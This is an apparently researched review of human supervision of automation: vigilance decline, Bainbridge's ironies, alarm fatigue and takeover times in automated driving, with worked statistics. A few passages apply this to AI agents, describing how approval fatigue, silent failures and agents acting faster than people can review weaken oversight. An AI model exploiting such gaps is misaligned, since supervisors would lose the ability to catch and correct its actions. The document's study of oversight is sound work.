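# Takeover timing and alarm fatigue in human supervision of automated systems and AI agents

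## What supervising an automated system requires of a person

In many automated systems, the machine does the work while a person, the supervisor, watches and is ready to intervene. An intervention is any act that stops, corrects or replaces what the system does. Drivers supervise cars that steer themselves, operators supervise chemical plants and power stations, and nurses respond to monitors on hospital wards. Since 2025 researchers have also studied people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by acting on files, programs, websites or accounts. Safety arguments often rely on the supervisor to catch the machine's mistakes. Whether that is reasonable depends on what must happen for a person to stop the system in time once it starts to do something harmful.

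### The steps of an intervention

For a person to prevent harm from an automated system, six things must happen in order. A sign of the trouble must appear, the person must notice it, understand what it means, decide to intervene, and act, and the action must take effect before the harm occurs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, names two broader requirements: enough understanding to recognise that action is needed, and enough control to carry it out. The six-step list is more useful for measurement because each step takes its own time and fails in its own way.

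Suppose a car is controlling its own steering and speed at 100 km/h when a wreck blocking the lane comes into view 150 metres ahead. Under hard braking on a dry road (about 7 metres per second squared), the car needs about 55 metres to stop. That leaves 95 metres before braking must begin, which the car covers in about 3.4 seconds. This is the time budget, the time between the signal and the moment after which intervening no longer prevents the harm. Within it, the driver has to notice the wreck, understand the situation, decide what to do and move a foot to the pedal.

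Each step can fail on its own. If a bend hides the wreck until it is 60 metres away, the time budget shrinks to a fifth of a second, too short for even an alert driver to respond. A driver looking at a phone may miss a wreck in plain view, and one who sees it may mistake it for slow traffic. A driver who understands the situation may still wait a moment to see whether the car will brake by itself, which is a failure of decision and probably a tempting one in a car that has always braked before. The driver may also press the wrong pedal, or do everything right on ice and still slide into the wreck.

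Doing one step well cannot make up for failing at another. If each of the six steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time when the steps before it have succeeded, all six succeed only about 74 per cent of the time.

### Watching continuously, and waiting for a call

Supervisors work under two different arrangements, which the car industry has defined most carefully. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the person is still driving and must watch both the road and the system, ready to correct the steering or speed at any moment. At level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person may do other things until the system signals them to take over. *Levels of Automation*, from the American road safety regulator NHTSA,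 sums up level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and level 3 as "System drives, you must be available to take over upon request".

That call is a takeover request, and the time from the request to the person's first deliberate control input is the takeover time. (SAE's own term is "request to intervene". SAE also keeps the verb "supervise" for levels 1 and 2, although a person at level 3 who may have to replace the system is a supervisor in the ordinary sense.)

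The SAE standard illustrates the difference between monitoring and receptivity with a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having been monitoring it. At level 3 the person only has to be receptive to alerts, while at level 2 the driver must act without waiting for one. One of SAE's examples is close to the wreck above: a level 3 traffic-jam feature meets a crash scene it cannot handle and issues a takeover request, and the person takes over and steers around the scene. The request makes the need to take over much harder to miss, and SAE expects a level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing it. But the person may have been reading, and then has to work out what is happening on the road from scratch.

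A silent failure is a failure of the automated system that triggers no alarm or request. At level 2, the driver is responsible for catching silent failures. In SAE's example, the driver notices that the cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes. At level 3, the system monitors its own performance, and the person need respond only to requests and to obvious faults such as a burst tyre. Nobody is therefore responsible for catching a fault that the system fails to detect and the person has no way of feeling. SAE's example of something the person may overlook is a wing mirror whose glass has fallen out, which is fairly harmless, but a sensor that has stopped registering pedestrians would be dangerous.

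In an interview with SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a spokesman for the standard insisted that there are "no in-betweens". That is fair as a classification of features but less reliable as a description of people, since a level 2 driver can always drift into waiting for a beep that the car was never built to give. The two arrangements largely apply to AI agents as well. A programmer who reads each action as the agent takes it is watching continuously, and one who leaves the agent running until it asks a question is waiting for a call. If a safety case assumes that the supervisor is watching continuously when they are actually waiting for a call, its protection against silent failures is lost.

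### Four possible outcomes

An intervention can be needed or not, and the supervisor can intervene or not.

| | The supervisor intervenes | The supervisor does not intervene, or does so too late |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention needed** | Harm prevented | Under-intervention |
| **Intervention not needed** | Over-intervention | System rightly left alone |

Under-intervention means failing to intervene when needed, or intervening too late. Both belong in the same category because they cause the same harm. Over-intervention means intervening when the system would have done as well or better alone.

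Unnecessary intervention can cause harm, as when a needless hard brake on a motorway causes the crash it was meant to avoid. Gaube and colleagues therefore expect the most demanding form of oversight to reduce the risks people introduce by intervening as well as those the AI creates. The problem appeared early in the process industries. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cites a 1980 experiment in which adding a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer too.

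A supervisor can always reduce either under-intervention or over-intervention by accepting more of the other. Someone who stops the system at the least doubt will rarely under-intervene, while someone who never touches it cannot over-intervene. Knowing that a supervisor caught 90 per cent of the failures is therefore of little use without also knowing how many times they stopped the system needlessly.

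### How attention declines during a long watch

The second step, noticing, has the longest experimental record. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more of the blips as a flight wore on, despite their training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

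Mackworth built a deliberately dull substitute for the radar. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, about once every hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and the observer had to report it. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

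Detection fell within the first half-hour and did not recover until the break, which restored it fully. In one variant, a telephone message after an hour encouraged the observer to try harder, and performance rose sharply. In another, observers were told to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, finds that breaks, interruptions and feedback on performance reduce the decline, and finds no benefit from urging people to be attentive. On that reading, the telephone message helped because it broke the monotony, and its content hardly mattered.

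Shalev calls the decline in detection drastic, while the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, with a slower fall over the rest of the two hours. In later experiments, detection usually stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15. The 2025 review reproduces curves from three laboratories, in which detection falls from about 85 to 75 per cent in one and from around 70 to slightly above 50 per cent in the other two. Performance therefore does not suddenly collapse at half an hour. The starting level is as worrying as the decline, because people in two of those three laboratories missed more than a quarter of the signals while still fresh.

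Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal, from their criterion, which is how sure they need to be before they report one. Sensitivity has a standard measure:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose an observer begins by reporting 84 per cent of real signals and wrongly reporting 16 per cent of non-signals. An hour later the figures are 69 and 7 per cent. Detection has dropped by 15 points, yet d′ is about 2 both times, because the observer distinguishes signals from non-signals as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them. Some experiments in the 1960s found a real loss of sensitivity, while others found only a stricter criterion. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding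 vigilance and its decrement* that the most recent work favours explaining the decline by a stricter criterion together with lapses, moments when the person is not attending at all.

The National Academies' chapter suggests that people adopt the stricter criterion because they learn over the session how rare the signals are. Detection gets worse as signals get rarer, and the supervisor of a good automated system may wait weeks for one, whereas Mackworth's observers had one every hundred seconds on average. On the other hand, a skipped step on the clock is gone in a second, while a wrong entry in an agent's log stays on the screen. The clock results are evidence that watching is unreliable, but their miss rates can't be applied directly to other jobs.

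### Bainbridge's argument

After noticing a problem, the supervisor still needs knowledge and skill for the remaining steps. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation erodes both while making them more important. Her argument is about industrial process control, and she supports it with earlier studies but no experiment of her own.

A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are mostly checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

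Taking over from an automated system requires practice. A skilled operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an unskilled one repeatedly overshoots the target in both directions. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again, and may struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own correction. Takeover is also likely to happen when conditions are abnormal, so the operator "needs to be more rather than less skilled", in Bainbridge's words, despite having had little recent practice.

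A supervisor's understanding of the plant also suffers, because people recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need a picture of its present state, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get the feel of the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The automatic system can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, so that the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control.

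Bainbridge thought the job of checking an automated system was close to impossible. She concluded from Mackworth's work that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens, but the measured declines do not support so strong a claim. She also argued that, however long people can pay attention, they cannot check a computer's decisions as they are made if it decides faster than they can and uses more information. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and the computer may have been given the task because human judgement was not good enough for it.

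Bainbridge offered several remedies. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, the system should do it automatically. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Operators can keep their skills by taking manual control for part of each shift or by practicing on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

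Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, whose users must follow a dense stream of actions produced faster than they can review it. They describe the evidence that agent users lose skill as still emerging, but users face the speed problem from the first day, whether or not they lose skill.

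### Three meanings of alarm fatigue

Bainbridge remarked that operators who deal with frequent alarms at least get plenty of practice, which is true when the alarms require thought. When most alarms need no action, people respond more slowly or stop responding. "Alarm fatigue" usually refers to this, but the term covers three different things.

Three things can weaken a person's response to an alarm. The first is habituation. People react less to a sound that repeats without consequence, whatever it means, much as they stop hearing a clock in their own kitchen. The second is tiredness from hours of work, which would slow the response even to a perfectly reliable alarm. The third is reasonable discounting, in which a person who has learned that the alarm is usually wrong gives it less weight. Network security analysts probably do this. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological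 models of attention system performance*, they must investigate large numbers of software alerts, most of them false. An analyst who puts off the hundredth alert of a familiar type may be fully awake and using their time sensibly.

Changing the conditions can help show whether people ignore alarms because of habituation, tiredness or distrust, which a count of ignored alarms cannot show. A new sound should help with habituation, and rest should help with tiredness. Neither gives people a reason to believe an alarm that is usually false. For that, the alarm has to be right more often or take less effort to check, and even then improvement may be slow. In vigilance experiments reviewed by the National Academies, people who had trained on rare signals kept detecting fewer of them after signals became common. Staff who have learned to distrust an alarm may well keep distrusting a better replacement.

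The term "approval fatigue" is ambiguous in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues use it to describe what happens when people stop paying close attention to an AI agent's repeated requests for permission. A user who approves the fortieth request without reading it may have stopped noticing the prompts, may be tired, or may have concluded from earlier requests that reading them is not worth the time.

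## Measuring how long a person needs to take over

Even when every takeover request is genuine and supervisors have no reason to distrust it, they need time to respond. Researchers have measured this time far more often in cars than anywhere else, and their averages range from under one second to almost twenty. Much of that variation comes from differences in what they timed and how urgently drivers had to respond, so a takeover time means little without both details.

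### Choosing when to stop the clock

Almost all experiments measure from the takeover request, but there is less agreement on when to stop. The international standard ISO 21959 measures up to the start of manual driving, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) found that researchers interpret that phrase in two ways. Some stop at the first visible sign of the driver getting ready, such as a hand on the wheel or the press of a button. Others wait for the first deliberate control input, usually a turn of the steering wheel beyond 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent. Takeover time in the strict sense ends at this later point. The thresholds exclude incidental movements, since a hand landing on the wheel may nudge it, and in some cars a light tap on the brake only switches the automation off.

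Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured several end points in one experiment. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator set to a motorway at 120 km/h. In the most distracting condition, the drivers played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself. The simulated system detected every situation it could not handle and never gave a false alarm.

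| What the Tetris players did after the request | Time by which 90 per cent had done it |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched the automation off | 7–8 s |
| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Someone could accurately quote a response time as short as 4 seconds or as long as 15 from this experiment, depending on which response they measured. The glances at the mirror and speedometer come closest to showing that the driver has begun to understand the traffic, but most drivers had switched off the automation well before 90 per cent had made those glances.

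Whether a distraction seems to matter can depend on which end point researchers measure. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues review an experiment by Marberger in which some drivers played Tetris on a mounted tablet and others listened to an audiobook. The Tetris players first looked at the road about 2 seconds later than the audiobook listeners, but the groups did not differ significantly in when they touched the wheel or switched the automation off. In an experiment by Wandtner, drivers texting on a handheld tablet took 1.78 seconds to get their hands on the wheel, compared with 1.33 seconds for those texting on a mounted one, but overall takeover time did not differ significantly.

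Even a deliberate input may be the wrong one. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 40 drivers in a simulator and found that 78 per cent first accelerated and steered instead of braking. About a third of those drivers later remembered braking. A 2-degree steering threshold would record many of these responses as prompt takeovers. Takeover time shows only when a person began to act, so studies need a separate measure of whether the person regained control.

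### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results. It includes 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

The 2.72-second average is a reasonable description of the literature, but it combines very different situations, so it isn't a general measure of how long drivers need. The longest mean comes from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown to take over and little reason to rush. Near the other extreme, drivers took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. Zhang and colleagues also accepted braking, steering or a button press as the end of the interval, and in a few cases the interval began with a hazard on the road instead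 of a request to take over.

The factors that change takeover time are more informative, and Zhang and colleagues examined them with three methods. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as drivers with and without a handheld device. Little else differs within a pair, so a difference in takeover time can count as an effect of the device, although each comparison rests on only 4 to 17 studies. They then correlated the mean takeover times with 18 features of the experiments, such as the drivers' age and the type of signal. This method uses far more data but cannot separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. For instance, experiments on level 3 cars usually gave drivers both another task and more time to respond.

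Finally, they fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of each feature with the others held constant and gives each study its own baseline. The model gives a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds for its reference case, an urgent situation in a level 3 car with no other traffic to consider. In this case, the request is audible and the driver is doing a visual task with both hands free.

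| Factor | Average difference within studies | Model estimate (reference case 2.15 s) |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower | 3.43 s if urgency is low |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower | 2.71 s |
| Visual task, hands free | 0.29 s slower | 1.95 s without the task |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster | Not in the model |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster | 2.66 s without sound |
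| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster | 1.80 s if vibration accompanies the sound |
| Other traffic | 0.49 s slower | 2.58 s |

Urgency matters most when using a published takeover time. Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time available. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast a driver is able to respond from how fast the driver is motivated to respond, a distinction drawn from earlier research on braking. Drivers who have time check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take control. A driver who takes 8 seconds with half a minute available might take only 3 if there were a wreck ahead. A time recorded in an emergency also does not show that people will respond as quickly when nothing looks urgent. A takeover time is therefore evidence only about situations that seem about as urgent to the supervisor as the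 one in the experiment.

The same distinction may explain why age had no clear effect, even though some studies compared drivers aged around 20 and around 70. Mental processing slows with age, but older drivers may choose to take over promptly or may become less absorbed in other activities.

A handheld device delays the driver physically, because they have to put it down and move their arms to the controls. According to Jarosch and colleagues, this mainly slows steering and does not necessarily slow the first press of the brake, which needs no hands. The delay also seems larger when the situation is less urgent. On real roads, people reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds on average to switch the automation off, compared with 3.5 seconds for people playing Tetris on a mounted screen. People searching through a bag on the back seat needed 5.1 seconds to take over.

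The evidence that sound and vibration work better than a purely visual signal comes from five or fewer studies per comparison, but the model's results agree with it. The reason is that people can miss a visual signal. Half of Favaro's participants reported that they had not noticed the takeover icon on the car's central screen. They had also received an audible warning, and some of them might not have responded without it.

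In the meta-analysis, the evidence that practice makes takeovers one second faster comes only from the comparisons within studies. According to the abstract, all three methods showed that experience speeds people up, but the 18 features used in the correlations and the model do not include earlier takeovers. The one-second gain is still credible, partly because repetition also mattered in an earlier model based on six simulator experiments.

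In a second meta-analysis, a 2025 paper summarised by the Greek road safety observatory NRSO, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis reviewed 51 studies of takeovers at levels 2 and 3. Sekadakis's *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving* gives the resulting equation in seconds. Both meta-analyses find that drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, with each extra second of time budget adding about 0.11 seconds in the newer equation. Takeovers are also slower at level 3 than at level 2 in both, by 0.3 seconds in the newer work and 0.5 in Zhang's model. Both find that drivers take over faster when alerted, though the newer estimate of the time saved is about 4 seconds and Zhang's within-study estimate is 0.6.

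The two studies conflict on other points. Sekadakis and Yannis found faster takeovers in heavier traffic, while Zhang and colleagues found slower ones. In the newer equation, each year of age adds 0.034 seconds, or about 1.4 seconds between a driver of 25 and one of 65. An urgent request adds 2.3 seconds, which appears to contradict Zhang's strongest result. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues defined urgency largely by the time available, whereas the newer equation includes the time budget separately, so its urgency term captures other differences between the scenarios.

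Sekadakis complains that the underlying studies define their terms inconsistently and often omit measures of spread, so I would expect two analyses of them to disagree on some points. The effects of available time and of alerting the driver seem reliable, at least in direction. I would not adjust a safety estimate for age or traffic without new measurements.

### Why the average misleads

Takeover times have a lopsided distribution. Nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but a few people take a very long time, which pulls the mean above the time a typical person needs. These slow responders are also the most likely to run out of time. Zhang and colleagues point out that collision risk depends on these outliers and not on the mean.

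Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph, once while monitoring the car and once while reading a magazine. According to *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017), a voice asked the drivers to resume control about a dozen times in each drive, and they had instructions to comply only when they felt safe. They changed modes with a button on a tablet in the centre console.

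| | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the car | 1.98 s | 4.57 s | 25.75 s |
| Reading a magazine | 3.18 s | 6.06 s | 20.99 s |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median and widened the spread of the middle half of the responses, but the slowest takeover came from someone who was only watching. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton concludes that designers have to accommodate the full range of response times rather than rely on a mean or median.

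That is sound advice, but a time of 25.75 seconds does not mean that anyone needed that long. The experiment also timed how long drivers who were already steering took to switch automation on after hearing it was available. Their median was between 4.2 and 4.4 seconds, and the slowest took almost 24, although they did not have to rebuild their awareness of the road. Drivers may therefore have spent most of the time in both directions choosing their moment and reaching for a button. The study measures what people do when nobody hurries them, which is the right measurement for a routine handover but probably too pessimistic for an emergency.

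The mean takeover time does give some information about slow responses. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times, so conditions that slow people down on average also tend to make their times more varied. If a distraction adds one second to the mean, it will probably add more than one second for the slowest drivers.

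Sometimes the problem appears almost entirely in the slow responses. In an experiment that Jarosch and colleagues cite, drivers occupied with a visual task did not reliably notice a purely visual takeover request. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 per cent of responses fall, was 20.1 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds when drivers did not depend on the visual signal alone. Most people who see an icon respond to it quickly, so the median could look acceptable even in a system that leaves one driver in twenty unaware of the request for 20 seconds.

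### Professional drivers and everyone else

Takeover times are much shorter in cars on real roads. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which Favaro and co-authors collected 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. If they had weighted the four manufacturers equally, the average would be at least 1.40 seconds. They presumably weighted each takeover equally instead, so the average mostly reflects the manufacturers with the most takeovers.

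The drivers of such cars are normally professional test drivers, who spend every working day watching the road and expecting the automation to fail. Ordinary drivers in Zhang's collection averaged 2.72 seconds, and those in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment had a median of 4.57 seconds even when they were only monitoring. Liang and colleagues present the low average as evidence that real cars and simulators give different results. The comparison cannot separate that explanation from the test drivers' training and constant readiness, which would produce the same gap.

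A figure of 1.14 seconds is thus a fair starting point for a trained supervisor who watches continuously and has no other task. It would be far too low for a commuter reading the news, or for anyone else who waits for an alert before taking over.

### From a mean to the share of people who are too slow

Safety estimates require the share of people who would take longer than the time budget. If a study reports only a mean and a standard deviation, estimating that share requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the takeover time follows a bell curve. It has no values below zero and has a long right-hand tail. Eriksson treated his data as lognormal, and Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution fitted their collection of mean takeover times better than a bell curve.

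Suppose the mean m is 3 seconds and the standard deviation s is 1.5 seconds. This is a realistic amount of spread. Liang and colleagues list one group of young drivers, who had been reading, with a mean of 3.61 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.79. The logarithm of the takeover time then has variance σ² and mean μ:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = ln(1.25) ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.099 − 0.112 = 0.987

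The median is e^μ, or about 2.7 seconds. Any other percentile is e^(μ + zσ), where z is the same percentile of a standard bell curve. For the 95th percentile, z is 1.645, which gives 5.8 seconds, and for the 99th it is 2.326, which gives 8.1 seconds. The share of people who take longer than a time budget b is 1 − Φ((ln b − μ)/σ), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x.

| Time budget | Too slow if times are lognormal | Too slow if times follow a bell curve |
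|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 41% | 50% |
| 5 s | 9% | 9% |
| 7 s | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 0.0002% |

If a system allowed exactly the mean takeover time, about four in ten people would not take over in time. The two distributions predict the same share of people slower than 5 seconds, but their predictions for the share slower than 10 seconds differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Many of the experiments had about 20 participants, and a group of that size would rarely include anyone slower than 10 seconds under either distribution. The data therefore cannot show which distribution is right for these long takeover times, where the choice matters most.

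Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median in 14 studies that reported both. The ratio in the example is 1.118, so the assumed distribution is about as skewed near the middle as the real ones. This small check doesn't cover the far tail, where a driver may be asleep. The 9 per cent is a reasonable estimate if the mean and standard deviation are right, but the 0.3 per cent depends heavily on the assumed shape.

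### Faults to look for in a published takeover time

Participants usually know that something is coming. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, list this among the limitations of the meta-analysis. Green, in *Takeover Time*, a critique of the field, adds that volunteers are on their best behaviour and that the sessions are too short for them to become bored or develop much trust in the system. Eriksson's participants were asked to change modes every 30 to 45 seconds, so they were readier than a driver whose last request came a month ago would be.

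Repetition also shortens measured takeover times. Ninety-two of Zhang's 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. An average over many trials therefore describes practised people. The first trial is the relevant one for a supervisor who will rarely face a takeover, so a report that does not give it separately has probably understated the time that supervisor needs.

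Simulator error is harder to correct for because its direction is uncertain. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people feel less danger in a simulator and so have less reason to hurry, which would make the measured times too long. They trust the direction of an effect more than the exact number of seconds. Kuehn and colleagues reply that simulator times correlate well with times in real vehicles, but this doesn't show that the simulator times are accurate, because the correlation would be just as high if simulators added a full second to every response.

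The most serious fault is to leave out people who never respond. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some participants did not react before the simulated collision, and that the reported means exclude them. A short time budget makes this worse because it cuts off every response that would have come later. The average takeover time can then look low because it excludes the slowest people, who crashed.

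Suppose that 2 per cent of the people in the worked example never respond and the other 98 per cent follow the lognormal distribution. The share who have not taken over within 10 seconds then rises from 0.3 per cent to about 2.3 per cent, and nearly all of them are people who are not counted in the mean. Kuehn and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the percentage of drivers who had responded by each moment after the request. Their simulated car stopped itself if nobody had taken over within 10 seconds, which happened in some cases. Such a plot shows the share of late responses directly, without assuming a distribution, up to the point where the observation ends.

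## Deciding how much warning to give and checking that control was regained

Changing the amount of warning also changes how drivers respond, so a designer cannot set the warning time by adding a margin to a measured response time. A driver who responds in time must still avoid the hazard, so the designer also needs to know whether the driver did, and what the car will do if nobody responds.

### People given longer take longer

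*"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings of 5 and 7 seconds. In a driving simulator, 32 BMW employees did a visually demanding task on a screen while the car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They had been told that the system was flawless. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash in the lane, and at the same moment a tone and an icon told the driver to take over. Half the drivers were then 5 seconds from the crash and half were 7. The researchers excluded four drivers because the crash scene had caught their attention, and compared the remaining 28 with 13 people who drove the route themselves, without any warning sound.

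With 5 seconds of warning, drivers who braked did so after an average of 2.06 seconds, and those who steered did so after 2.27. With 7 seconds, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65. Liang and colleagues also report mean takeover times, based on whichever input came first, of 2.10 seconds with the shorter warning and 2.89 with the longer one. With two more seconds of warning, drivers therefore responded about 0.8 seconds later and had about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

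Liang and colleagues list five other experiments that report a mean takeover time for each of several warnings. The last column of the table compares the shortest and longest warning in each experiment.

| Warnings compared | Mean takeover times | Change per extra second of warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 s (Gold and colleagues) | 2.10 and 2.89 s | +0.40 s |
| 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s | +0.13 s |
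| 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s | +0.11 s |
| 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s | +0.08 s |
| 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s | +0.01 s |
| 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s | −0.05 s |

Drivers usually take longer to take over when the warning is longer. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) also found this in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, a review of 36 simulator studies. But drivers always used less than half of the added time, and in most of the experiments far less. A longer warning therefore leaves more time for the manoeuvre, though somewhat less than a designer would expect from a takeover time measured under a shorter warning. For example, subtracting the 2.10 seconds in the first row from a 7-second warning leaves 4.9 seconds, but the drivers actually had 4.1.

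Published time budgets also need to be corrected for braking distance. In driving research, the budget normally runs until the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed, but a driver who means to stop has to act well before then. At 120 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 79 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 2.4 seconds. Gold's warnings of 5 and 7 seconds therefore left a driver who braked without steering about 2.6 and 4.6 seconds to start braking. On average, drivers in the 5-second group who braked had about half a second to spare. Drivers could also steer around the crash, which needed less room, because the middle lane was free.

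### How much warning is enough

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to determine how long a time budget should be. The studies they tabulate recommend from 5 to 15 seconds. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in traffic, speed and drivers, and some from the researchers' goals. One group wanted takeovers to be both safe and efficient, and chose 10 seconds after testing warnings of up to a minute. In another group's study, older people preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one.

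The review's main conclusion is that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U. When the time budget is shorter than the driver needs, the driver makes panicked manoeuvres or crashes. Outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, then level off, and decline slowly once the budget is much too long. One reason for the decline is that a very early request can look like a false alarm. A driver who looks up and sees an ordinary stretch of road may decide not to respond and still be reading when the hazard appears.

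Liang and colleagues drew the curve by reasoning from the studies and did not fit it to data, so a designer can't use it to find how many seconds of warning produce the best outcome. Their measure of outcome combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to remain high beyond the peak, so most of the decline is in comfort and efficiency. For someone concerned only with safety, warning drivers a few seconds too early is a much smaller mistake than warning them a few seconds too late, provided they still believe the warning.

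Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments and found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets make takeovers worse. They still recommend giving drivers more time. That seems right, because takeovers must get worse once the budget is short enough, though how short is uncertain.

Since no fixed budget suits every driver and road, Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive one:

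time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic and what the driver is doing, using cameras and sensors in the wheel and pedals. The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. In one experiment that tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

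Takeover time depends on the length of the warning, so the two terms in the formula are not independent. If a designer adds a 4-second buffer to the 2.10 seconds measured in Gold's 5-second group, the warning will be 6.1 seconds long. If takeover time rises steadily between Gold's two conditions, drivers given 6.1 seconds will take about 2.5 seconds to take over, leaving a buffer of only 3.6. A full 4-second buffer requires a warning of about 6.8 seconds. This correction is small and is based on two groups of about 15 people.

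Variation between drivers matters more. In the previous section's worked example, even with a 4-second buffer on top of the mean takeover time, about 2 per cent of drivers would not touch the controls within the time budget. The system has to either predict which drivers will be that slow or use a buffer long enough to cover them.

Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times in their table from the recommended time budgets and got an average buffer of 6 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because in 8 of the 11 studies the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the average partly reflects which warnings the researchers chose to try. One study that recommended 15 seconds also raises the average buffer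 from 5.3 to 6 seconds.

A car also cannot warn about something it has not yet detected. If its sensors can recognise an obstacle 200 metres away, it can give 6 seconds of warning at 120 km/h and 12 seconds at 60 km/h. A longer warning requires better sensors or a lower speed, unless the event can be predicted from the route, such as a motorway exit.

### Controlling the car and controlling the situation

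Researchers measure how soon drivers make their first input much more often than what drivers do afterward. All 36 studies in the review by Soares and colleagues reported takeover times, but only nine reported how close in time the car came to a collision, and only eight reported how many drivers crashed.

Gold and colleagues assessed the quality of the driving by recording the strongest acceleration in any direction after the takeover request, since hard braking and sharp swerving bring the tyres closer to losing grip.

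| | 5 seconds from the crash | 7 seconds from the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over from automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Already driving manually | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

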